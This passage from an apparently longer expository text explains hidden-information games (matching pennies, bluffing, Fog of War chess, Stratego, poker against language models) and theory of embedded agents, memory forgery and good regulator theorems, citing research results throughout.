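Unless p is ½, one of these is positive, and a guesser who knows p can gain from it. The hider can avoid losing on average only by randomising evenly. By the same calculation, the guesser must randomise evenly too. Neither player then gains or loses on average, so the game's value is zero, and covering the coin saves the hider one point per game.

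The guesser's belief that the coin is heads should equal p, but the hider chooses p, and the rules of the game don't specify it. A sensible choice depends on what the guesser will do, which depends on what the guesser believes about p. A guesser who puts heads at 0.6 will choose heads. A hider who expects that will hide tails, and a guesser who expects that will switch to tails. This cycle stops only when p is 0.5 and the guesser believes that it is.

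In a POMDP, an agent can work out its best action from its belief, but the guesser can't work out how to play from a correct belief alone. When the guesser correctly believes that the odds are even, heads and tails have the same average payoff. The guesser should still randomise, because a hider who noticed the guesser choosing heads every time would always hide tails. The guesser's belief doesn't include how the hider could respond.

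### What a bluff is worth

A small change turns matching pennies into a kind of poker. Each player puts 1 point into the pot. Someone then tosses a coin and shows it only to one player, the bettor. Heads is the winning hand for the bettor, and tails is the winning hand for the other player, the caller. The bettor can give up and lose 1 point, or bet another point. If the bettor bets, the caller can give up and lose 1 point, or call. After a call, both players look at the coin, and the one with the losing hand loses 2 points.

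The bettor should always bet with heads. If the bettor also bets with tails a fraction b of the time, the probability of heads after a bet is 1 / (1 + b), so the caller's belief depends on how often the bettor bluffs.

| How often the bettor bets with tails | Probability of heads after a bet | Caller's best reply | Bettor's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | Give up | 0 |
| One time in three | ¾ | Either | ⅓ |
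| Always | ½ | Call | 0 |

The middle row shows the best the bettor can do. If the coin were visible, the bettor would win 1 point with heads and lose 1 with tails, for an average of 0. A bettor who never bluffs also averages 0 and gains nothing from hiding the coin, because the bet reveals it.

The caller has to call two bets out of three to keep the bettor from bluffing more often. At that rate, a bluff loses 1 point on average, the same as giving up. The gain from bluffing comes when the coin is heads. Because the caller can't safely give up every time, a winning hand earns an average of 5/3 of a point instead of 1.

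### Why a hidden position cannot be solved alone

A chess engine can search from the current position alone because the best result from there doesn't depend on any other part of the game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a variant of matching pennies to show that this fails when information is hidden. Chance tosses a coin, and only the hider sees the result. The hider then either sells the coin, which pays 0.5 points for heads and −0.5 for tails, or plays. If the hider plays, the guesser calls heads or tails, and the hider loses 1 point if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

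Let h be the probability that the guesser says heads. The hider compares:

```
coin is heads:   play for 1 − 2h    or sell for  0.5
coin is tails:   play for 2h − 1    or sell for −0.5
```

If h is ¼, playing and selling give the hider the same score in both cases, and the hider averages zero. For any other h, the hider can average the difference between h and ¼. A guesser who says heads half the time, as in ordinary matching pennies, can lose an average of a quarter of a point per game. Swapping the two sale prices changes the right value of h to ¾.

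The coin, the payoffs for guessing and the guesser's view are the same in both versions. The right guess still depends on the price of a sale that did not happen, because that price affects which coins the hider is willing to play with.

A natural but unsafe shortcut is to estimate how the hider has played so far, turn this into a belief, and solve the rest as a new game. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the guesser starts with a rough plan for the whole game in which the hider plays three quarters of the heads and half of the tails. When the hider plays, the guesser therefore believes the coin is heads with probability 0.6 and always guesses heads. A hider who knew this would sell every head and play every tail, for an average of 0.75 points. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that the shortcut is unsafe even when the belief comes from optimal play. In this game, optimal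 play makes heads and tails equally likely whenever the guesser has to guess, so always guessing heads seems as good as any other strategy, even though the hider can exploit it in the same way.

In a safer method, the guesser remembers both a belief and, for each face of the coin, the payoff that the hider could have expected against the old plan. When solving the rest of the game, the guesser lets an imaginary hider take that payoff instead of playing on. If the guesser then tries "always heads", the imaginary hider leaves when the coin is heads and stays when it is tails, which exposes the plan's weakness because the guess is then always wrong. A player with hidden information may therefore need to remember what the opponent could have had elsewhere in the game, while a chess player needs only the full current state.

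### What each player knows about the other

Suppose White can't tell position A from position B. In B, Black's behaviour depends on which positions Black can't rule out, and these may include a position C that White knows is not the actual one. White's best move in A can therefore depend on C, and through C on further positions. A position can be excluded from this chain only if it is *common knowledge* that it is not the actual one, meaning that both players know this, both know that both know it, and so on.

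In two-player hold'em the chain contains at most 1.6 million pairs of hands. A computer can list them all, and the methods behind the first strong poker programs relied on this. In the chess position with the locked pawns, the chain contains every combination of White's and Black's hidden arrangements, about 4 × 10¹⁸. Zhang and Sandholm also found two positions, each reached after only two moves by each side, that are nine links apart. If one of them is the true position, everyone knows that the other is false, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on up to eight levels, but not nine.

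### How Obscuro chooses a move

Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess, begins each turn by updating a complete list of the positions, including castling and *en passant* rights, that fit everything it has observed. It doesn't have time to analyse a long list, so it adds randomly chosen positions from the list to the set it will study until that set has at least 256, or all of them if there are fewer.

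Obscuro builds a game tree from these positions and part of its search on the previous move. The tree includes the positions that Obscuro considers possible, and those that the opponent might consider possible if one of these were true. It leaves out positions further along this chain of what each player considers possible. This is risky because an ignored position can affect which move is right, and Zhang and Sandholm concede that the method has no guarantee in the worst case. Obscuro also gives its imaginary opponent the option to leave the game for a payoff based on Obscuro's earlier search, which is meant to avoid the kind of mistake the guesser makes in the coin game.

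Next it searches for an equilibrium between its own strategy and the opponent's, using a version of *counterfactual regret minimisation*. The algorithm plays out the tree against itself many times. At each decision it keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much better each move would have done than the mixture of moves it used. It then shifts probability towards the moves with the most regret. In matching pennies, this kind of process pushes a guesser who says heads too often back towards tails.

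At the same time, another part of the program extends the tree where play is likely to go. In each extension, one side follows its current strategy while the other also tries alternatives, and then they swap roles. Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess, estimates the value of each new position as if both players could see the board. In tests with five seconds per move, the tree grew to about a million nodes and reached a depth of almost eleven half-moves.

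When time runs out, Obscuro has a probability for each move. If its new strategy seems worse against an opponent in some situation than the earlier search had indicated, it plays the most probable move. Otherwise it chooses at random among the most probable move and up to two others. Those others must have kept some probability throughout the second half of the search, which excludes moves that had it only briefly.

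The opening shows why randomising helps. After White advances the c-pawn two squares and Black replies with the queen's pawn, White's queen can go to a4 and attack the black king along a diagonal. Black can't see the queen there and gets no warning. White usually makes a quieter move that threatens to win a pawn, and plays the queen move only occasionally. No reply by Black deals with both threats, so White gains almost a pawn on average. If Black could predict White's choice, Black could prepare for that threat. Zhang and Sandholm remark that a player whose opponent can predict every move is in effect letting that opponent play regular chess.

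### Winning without knowing where the pieces are

Obscuro scored 85.1 percent in 1,000 games against the best earlier program. It won 97 of 100 completed games against people with a wide range of ratings, then beat the top-ranked player by 16 games to 4. Twenty games is a small sample for such an unpredictable game, but the result would be unlikely between equally strong players (p = 0.012). In its matches against people, Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

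Zhang and Sandholm also played the full program against versions of itself with one part changed:

| Change | Score of the full program |
|---|---|
| A simple count of pieces and visible squares replaces Stockfish's evaluation | 81.9 percent |
| No limit on the number of moves to randomise among | 70.2 percent |
| In positions that only the opponent thinks possible, Obscuro keeps its strategy from the previous turn | 58.0 percent |
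| Every possible situation of the opponent gets equal weight | 53.3 percent |

Obscuro's belief normally gives half the weight to equal probabilities and half to what its last search predicted about the opponent's moves. Removing the prediction (last row) did some harm, but much less than the other changes. Obscuro seems to get most of its strength from judging chess positions well and choosing moves that do reasonably well across many possibilities, and rather little from estimating precisely which possibility is true.

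The game wouldn't be simple even for a player who knew the true position, because that player might still have to randomise to keep the opponent uncertain. In one endgame, Zhang and Sandholm suppose that White can see everything. White's best plan is to give up a rook to draw out the black king, then attack it with a bishop from one of two squares, chosen by a fair coin flip. Black has to guess where the bishop is, so White wins at once half the time.

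Players can also bluff when pieces are hidden. In another game, White used a bishop to capture on a square it knew Black was defending. Black could have taken the bishop but would have risked losing its own queen in return, because it couldn't rule out that an unseen white queen was guarding the bishop.

Good play when the position is hidden includes losses that look like blunders. Obscuro occasionally leaves its king open to an attack by the queen on a4 and loses on the third move, to a tactic any beginner could find by luck. In 10,000 games against itself, ten ended within six moves by each side, all through attacks of this type. Zhang and Sandholm argue that most or all of these games may be part of optimal play, since a player who guarded against everything would lose more in the long run.

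### Stratego and Generals.io

Obscuro's method of listing every possible position would not work in Stratego, because no computer could store 10³³ arrangements. Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, learns to sample from the possibilities instead. It first learns to play through games against itself. A second network, the belief network, then learns from such games, in which every piece's identity is recorded, to predict the hidden pieces from what a player can see. It predicts them one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can produce likely complete arrangements without listing the rest.

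Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces and simulates its candidate moves from them, up to 40 turns ahead. It then raises the probability of the moves that did best on average and picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities. Against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more major Stratego titles than anyone else, it won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. DeepNash, an earlier program from DeepMind, had won 19 of 28 at the 2023 championship and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost at least 3 million dollars to train, compared with less than 8,000 dollars for Ataraxos.

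Ataraxos has no model of Niemeijer. Its belief network describes an opponent who plays as Ataraxos does, which is how it gets out of the circle in which each player's belief depends on the other's strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its value against any opponent, so a player who is close to equilibrium can afford to be wrong about how this opponent plays. Sokota and colleagues measured how much the beliefs contribute, using the Elo scale, on which a lead of 70 points corresponds to an expected score of about 60 percent:

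| How Ataraxos chooses its moves | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Search, with beliefs that suit an opponent who moves at random | 2148 |
| Search, with learned beliefs | 2218 |
| Search, with learned beliefs but free to depart from its trained strategy | 1733 |

Search helped even with crude beliefs, and better beliefs probably helped more, though the margins of error for the two overlap slightly. In the last row, the search had no penalty for straying from the agent's trained strategy. It relied too heavily on predictions that held only for opponents like the agent itself, and the agent played far worse than it did without search.

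A player's beliefs depend on the other players' strategies even when they are all on the same side. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. What a hint reveals depends partly on which hints the partner would have given if they had seen different cards. Sokota and colleagues' program used the same methods and reached the maximum score in 90 percent of three-player games.

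In 2026 a program also surpassed human players at Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer by having it play itself for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

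### Poker programs and language models

Programs beat top professionals at poker earlier. Libratus, which used Brown and Sandholm's safe methods for solving part of a game, was the first to do so at two-player no-limit hold'em. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) describe their own program, GTO Wizard AI, as the strongest they know of. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer championship, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and a strong professional typically wins about 5 per hundred hands.

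Provost and colleagues had GTO Wizard AI play 5,000 hands against each of several language models. The best of them, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands after an adjustment for luck. GPT-4 lost 136, about twice as much as a player who folds every hand. Some of the errors came from losing track of visible facts. In about 2 percent of hands, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its own two cards were the same suit.

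The models also based their bets on the hand they held, with little regard for which hands they might appear to hold. When the other player opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best cards, so an observant opponent could read its hand from its bet, as with the bettor who never bluffs. Better guidance can apparently make up for much of this weakness. *PokerSkill* (2026) describes a system in which language models play at expert level without extra training or a program that computes equilibria. The system's results are within the margin of error of those from much more expensive systems.

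The losses against GTO Wizard AI may understate how vulnerable the models were, because that program doesn't adapt to its opponents. It punishes bad moves, but not reasonable moves that a player makes too often. In matching pennies, a guesser who says heads every time breaks even against a hider who randomises evenly, but loses every game to a hider who has noticed the pattern.

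## When the memory is itself part of the world

The standard model separates the memory from the world, with only observations and actions passing between them, but no real memory is separate in this way. A rover's memory is a chip exposed to the same cold and radiation as the rocks around it, and a chess player's memory is a brain in the same room as the board. An *embedded agent* is an agent that is physically part of the world it models. To reason about such an agent, we call the world and the memory together the *universe*, with state U = (W, M).

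### Counting the states of a small universe

A short argument seems to prove that no embedded agent can hold an exact model of its universe:

1. The memory is part of the universe, so the state of the universe fixes the state of the memory.
2. The agent knows things only through its memory state, so it can't tell apart two universe states that contain the same memory state.
3. The universe has more possible states than the memory.
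4. Therefore, at least two universe states contain the same memory state, and the agent can't tell them apart.

Suppose a universe consists of five lamps, each on or off, and some of the lamps are the agent's memory. The agent can look at the others and set its own lamps in response.

| Lamps in the memory | Lamps outside | Universe states | Universe states per memory state | Can the memory copy every outside lamp? |
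|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 16 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 32 | 8 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 32 | 4 | Yes |

The three outside lamps have eight possible patterns, but the two lamps in the memory have only four. So whatever rule the agent uses to set its lamps, at least two outside patterns must lead to the same memory state.

The last row shows a gap in the argument. An agent with three lamps can copy the two outside lamps onto two of its own and switch its third lamp off. Just afterwards, only four of the 32 universe states can occur, and each contains a different memory state, so the memory determines the state of the whole universe. Premise 3 therefore has to be about the states that can occur once the agent has looked. If the outside lamps can show any pattern, the memory needs at least half of all the lamps to copy them. A chess player can know the whole position because the board has far fewer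 possible states than the player's brain, but that brain could not copy the state of the whole room.

The argument also has a form in bits. Let H(U) and H(M) be the average uncertainty about the universe and the memory beforehand. Anyone who knows U also knows M, so:

```
H(U | M) = H(U) − H(M)
```

If all 32 patterns are equally likely and the memory has two lamps, 5 − 2 = 3 bits of uncertainty remain. A memory of k lamps can remove at most k bits, so the universe can be reconstructed only if there were at most k bits of uncertainty about it to begin with, however many lamps the universe has.

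*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves a version of this for physics. No observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* (Mayburov, 2004) explains that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole system. The theorem only rules out distinguishing *all* the states, so an observer may still be able to distinguish a great many.

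### A map that has to include itself

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) reach a similar conclusion about models in *Embedded Agency*, arguing that an agent "can't fit inside its own head." They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside her environment, so a complete model of it would have to include Emmy, her model, and the model's description of itself.

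This matters for learning, because Bayes' theorem only moves probability between hypotheses that the agent already has. Many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume *realizability*, meaning that the true hypothesis has nonzero probability from the start. If Emmy can't store any true hypothesis, those guarantees don't apply to her.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.6 or that it has probability 0.4, and starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will often differ by ten or so, which gives odds of about 58 to 1 for a false hypothesis. Since the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, the agent will forever swing between being nearly certain of one hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.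 Even so, its total surprise never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than 1 bit, because each hypothesis started with a probability of one half.

A model inside the world can also change the thing it models. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and choose a different route to prove it wrong. Wolpert (2017) proved a theorem about this kind of problem in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. No predicting device can correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, its answer wasn't no, and if it answers no, its answer was no. No device can therefore answer every question about its universe correctly, even if the universe is finite and the device has unlimited computing power.

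A second device could predict the first one's answer, but two independent devices can't both predict each other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will say yes, and ask Alice whether Bob will say no. If Bob is right, their answers are the same, and if Alice is right, they differ. Wolpert's theorems limit what a device can correctly report, which is different from what its memory determines. The first device's answer is a function of its own state, so it can be reconstructed from that state.

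Self-reference can exclude the true environment from an agent's hypotheses. This happens to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. No program can compute what AIXI does, so its hypotheses don't include a universe that contains AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a variant that tries to predict its own actions as well as its observations. They proved that it can fail to learn even a world in which each observation repeats the last action. However, the proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself.

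Other agents avoid the problem with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) used this idea to define agents that predict their own actions and whose hypotheses include the true universe, with the agents in it. Self-reference alone therefore doesn't rule out a true hypothesis. But these agents still need unlimited computation, which no physical agent has. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation.

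### Programs that print themselves

There is also a more down-to-earth reply to the claim that an agent can't fit inside its own head. A *quine* is a program that prints its own text. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is exactly these two lines. The program specifies its whole text without containing an endless series of nested copies.

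In the same way, a description can specify a universe much larger than itself. Imagine a row of a million tiles, alternately black and white, with a note lying on the first tile. The note gives the number of tiles and their alternating colours, and describes its own text by the quine's method. The note describes the whole universe exactly, including itself, and takes up very little of it.

The objection defeats the regress argument, because a model that includes itself doesn't have to be as large as what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant's wording is more careful than their slogan. They say only that an embedded agent can't hold an exact model "in any straightforward way", and they accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions.

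The counting argument still holds, because it concerns telling many possible universes apart, while a quine describes only one. If each tile could be either colour, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and a note of 1,000 bits could distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Almost every pattern would be too irregular for any note of that length to describe.

A true description also isn't enough to reconstruct the universe. Suppose one of the alternating tiles could turn over without changing the note. The same note would then occur in two different universes, so even when the note was true, the agent would have to look at the tile to know which universe was real.

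### Knowing the laws, the state and the consequences

The laws of a universe are the part most likely to have a short description. In Conway's Game of Life, a universe is an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. A cell with exactly three living neighbours (out of eight) will be alive at the next step, a cell with exactly two will stay as it is, and every other cell will be dead. This is the entire rule p, but the rule alone doesn't determine which cells are alive now. A ten-by-ten patch of the grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, so recording an arbitrary one takes 100 bits.

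When chance is involved, knowing the laws of the world tells an agent even less about its state. In the two-state example, the laws are just two probabilities, and an agent that knows both can watch the sensor forever without becoming more than 92.5 percent sure of the state.

Life has no randomness, so the starting pattern, the rule and the number of steps so far determine the present pattern. If the memory holds all three, g can reconstruct the present state by running the rule forward. The step count also takes memory, about 20 bits for a million steps.

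But an embedded agent has to run the rule inside the universe it is calculating, while that universe keeps changing. If the universe takes ten steps in the time the agent needs to calculate one, then after 1,000 steps the agent has only reached step 100, and it keeps falling further behind. It can catch up only if there is a shortcut, as there is in the row of tiles, where a tile's colour depends only on whether its number is odd or even.

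An agent can therefore have enough information without being able to use it in time. In Wolpert's example, someone hears the product of two huge prime numbers. The product determines both primes, but the listener may have no practical way to find them. Demski and Garrabrant call uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs *logical uncertainty*. More thinking can reduce this uncertainty without any new observation, but it can't reveal which way up a hidden tile is. The usual Bayesian theory leaves out logical uncertainty because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

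### When the world rewrites the memory

In the park game, a passer-by moved White's queen but didn't change White's memory. If the memory is part of the world, something can also change the memory while the board stays the same. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could at least detect such a change.

In their model, the memory is a record of the agent's past observations and actions, and the environment rewrites the entire record after each action. It may keep the old record and add one accurate entry, but it can also write anything else, including a false history.

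An agent that follows a fixed rule can catch some forgeries by working out what it would have done at each point in the record. If the record contains any other action, it must be false. A careful forger can pass this test by repeatedly letting the record grow by ten accurate steps, deleting the last five, and changing the final remaining observation. Every action left in the record is still one the agent would have taken. After 1,000 steps, the record contains only about 500 and the forger has altered it about 100 times, but the test finds no errors.

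A reliable watch would reveal the missing steps, but not every forged memory. Suppose two worlds leave the agent's memory intact, and one always shows 0 while the other always shows 1. Orseau and Ring argue that an agent that only wants to predict well will eventually act so regularly in both that a program can work out its actions. A third world can then switch the agent's memory between the two records at every step, so that it remembers a lifetime of 0s at one moment and of 1s at the next. Each record has the right length and contains the right actions. An agent that seeks reward can be vulnerable in the same way.

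They think an agent that seeks knowledge is safer, because no environment can keep predicting its experiments forever, so it can fall for only finitely many forgeries. They give arguments for these claims about particular agents, not complete proofs. They acknowledge that a forger might be able to transform a knowledge-seeking agent's existing record without predicting the agent. Encryption doesn't solve the problem in general either, because some environments give the agent no way to write to its own memory.

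Orseau and Ring proved that some environments require random behaviour. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions at each step, and the environment gives it the same memory before its second action as before its third. From the third action on, the agent gets 1 point whenever its action differs from its second one. Otherwise it gets nothing, and the environment restores that same memory. An agent with a fixed rule repeats its second action every time and never scores, while an agent that tosses a coin averages half a point per step. In the three-state world, one bit of memory worked better than a coin, but here the environment would erase the bit.

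An agent that knows the world can change its memory can't be sure how long it has existed or what it has done. To choose an action, it has to predict what its future self will do with the next memory, but that future self will be just as unsure about its past, including the present choice. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent might have taken, giving more weight to simpler environments and earlier times. They suspect that there is no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities. A record of a long life could come from a world that has lasted that long or from one that writes the same record at every step.

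These results show what some environments could do, but they don't make ordinary memories untrustworthy. Most damage to a computer's memory is accidental, and engineers can guard against it by storing duplicates. The duplicates can't guarantee that the agent's memory is accurate, because they are also part of the world.

We can also treat the memory as part of the world instead of part of the agent. If the environment writes the whole memory at each step, the memory is an observation and the rest of the agent is memoryless, which is why random behaviour can help it.

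### A world that is always bigger

A POMDP can still describe the agent's situation when the agent is inside the world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* for universes like the Game of Life, which can carry out any computation and in which each cell responds only to nearby cells. Their agent is an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of internal states, made of cells in the grid.

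Anything outside the agent's memory must pass through the cells around it to affect it. If the memory is a ten-by-ten block, 44 surrounding cells can affect it within one step and 96 within two. Lewandowski and colleagues treat these surrounding cells as the agent's input. The next memory depends only on this input and the current memory, which is the "no clairvoyance" condition again. The agent is therefore equivalent to one with a memory that acts on a POMDP. By the same reasoning, a blow to the head is an observation, even if the agent's designer didn't intend it as one.

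The POMDP has a *countably infinite* number of states, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. At any moment only finitely many cells are alive, but there is no limit to how many. This is the strongest form of the counting argument. However large the agent is, it has finitely many memory states, so at least one of them must be compatible with infinitely many states of the world. This conclusion depends on the universe being infinite. In a finite one, as with the five lamps, the agent might make up more than half of the universe. A finite memory also limits what the agent can do. If its input never changes, an agent with n internal states must return to an earlier state within n steps, so it can't produce a repeating pattern with a period longer than n.

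Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an agent in such a world should never stop learning, and they propose a measure of how well it keeps adapting. Their measure uses *algorithmic complexity*, K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. *Interactivity* is how much the agent's past behaviour shortens the description of its future behaviour:

```
interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)
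```

Here are three ways an agent could behave for the next 1,000 steps if its input doesn't change:

| Output | Shortest program | Shortest program, given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Very short | Very short | About 0 |
| A new coin toss at each step | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | About 0 |
| A repeat of its last 1,000 coin tosses | About 1,000 bits | Very short | About 1,000 bits |

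A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. It also requires memory, since the agent in the last row has to store 1,000 tosses to repeat them. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity and can't exceed that capacity by more than a constant.

No program can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues used prediction errors instead in their experiments. One copy of a predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and interactivity is the frozen copy's total error minus the learning copy's. By definition, an agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero. The measure is therefore a useful test of continual learning, but it doesn't prove that agents with other goals must keep learning. In the two-state example, an agent that knows both probabilities has to keep updating its belief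 about the state but has nothing left to learn about the rules. The researchers describe their link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative.

The experiments had no outside world. The agent observed only its own previous action, which was a list of 1,000 numbers, and planned ten actions ahead. It tried to choose actions that the frozen predictor would get wrong and the learning predictor would get right. The experiments tested two kinds of neural network for choosing the actions, each up to four layers deep. The standard kind, which sets negative values to zero between layers, soon collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern. The purely linear kind sustained its interactivity by producing waves that slowly changed shape. A fixed linear rule could predict a short stretch of these waves, but only a rule that kept changing could follow them for longer. Making the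 linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that unstable training could partly explain why the standard network failed. Planning ten actions ahead with four layers is like training a network forty layers deep, which makes training unstable.

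## What an agent's success shows about its memory

An agent's success in a world it can't fully see is evidence of what it knows. A courier who finds every address in a city without street signs must have learned the streets somehow. Researchers have proved several theorems about what an agent must contain, given how well it performs.

An agent's success could depend on knowing the world's rules (p and σ in the model) or its current state. A chess player knows the rules of a game in the next room without knowing the position, and a child watching that game can see the position without knowing how a knight moves.

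### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that anything that controls a system well has to model it. They hoped to give neurology a theoretical basis, since the result would imply that a brain has to model its surroundings to keep the organism alive.

In their set-up, a system is in a random state S. The regulator responds with an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy, H(Z). Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely, and a room is comfortable if its thermostat heats on cold days and cools on hot ones. If the thermostat instead heats or cools with equal probability on hot days, the room is comfortable three quarters of the time and too hot otherwise, so H(Z) is 0.81 bits. Moving probability from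 a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, and cooling on every hot day lowers it to zero.

By the same argument, an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome from the same system state. It could still choose at random between actions that lead to that outcome, and Conant and Ashby concede that such a regulator can be optimal without being a model, though they call it unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, so its action is a function of the system's state, which is all they mean by a model.

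The weakness is that this function can be constant. A thermostat that heats at full power all year, until the room is equally hot in every season, also has an H(Z) of zero. It therefore counts as a good regulator and a model of the weather, even though it never responds to the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy but doesn't reveal much about models. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees S exactly, so the regulator doesn't need memory.

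*Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post by John Wentworth, repairs the theorem by having the regulator store its data in a memory before it finds out which task it faces. The regulator is then like a student who has to learn the whole subject, rather than memorise one answer, because any question could be on the exam. If every difference in what the data imply about the system would change the best action in some task, the memory must keep everything the data reveal about the system.

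*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for agents that can't fully observe their world. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. A thermostat senses only whether the room has reached 20 degrees, and turns the heating off if it has and on if it hasn't. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heating off, it alternates between 20 and 19. An observer can interpret "off" as the belief that the room is at 20 degrees and "on" as the belief that it is at 19, and these beliefs are correct at every step.

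Virgo and colleagues showed that an observer can interpret any successful regulator in this way, at least when nothing in the world or the agent is random. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" that the door is open never changes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a particular regulator keeps track of anything.

### Reading the rules from an agent's bets

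*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the world's rules can be worked out from the choices of an agent that can pursue many goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the world state, doesn't randomise, and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that, for every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the maximum failure rate.

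To find the probability p that action a leads from state s to state s′, an examiner offers the agent a series of bets:

1. The agent must visit s and take action a there n times.
2. Its first action commits it to one of two predictions, that it will land in s′ at most r times or that it will do so more than r times. It succeeds if the prediction comes true.
3. The examiner notes which prediction the agent chooses, then repeats the offer for every r from 0 to n.

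The best prediction changes from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of landings. Here are some of the chances if p is 0.3 and n is 10:

| r | At most r landings | More than r landings | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than r |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

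If an agent switches at r = 3, then p is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 visits, a switch at r = 30 would narrow the range to between 0.296 and 0.306. The examiner needs to see only the agent's first action in each case, not its internals.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but only where the two chances are close. At r = 2, the wrong prediction succeeds 62 percent as often as the right one, so an agent with a failure rate below 0.38 can't afford to choose it. The other rows leave even less room for error. In general, if the agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

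```
√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

A goal with 100 visits has 201 sub-goals, two for each visit and one for the first action. If p is 0.3 and the failure rate is at most 0.1, the error is at most 0.048.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need to know how probable those outcomes are. To have the best chance of reaching a state in one step, it only has to know which action is most likely to lead there. Given two actions, it would make the same choice whether their chances of reaching the state were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

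A test of the method used agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method's average error still fell at about the rate the theorem gives as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is equally competent at every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent whose action depends only on the goal and the current state must fall below any fixed standard on some long enough goal. They therefore check one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. With 100 visits, a transition probability of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, their bound on the error is 0.032. Longer goals would not reduce the 0.026 of this that comes from the failure rate. The examiner must also know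 the true probability to certify that the agent has it right.

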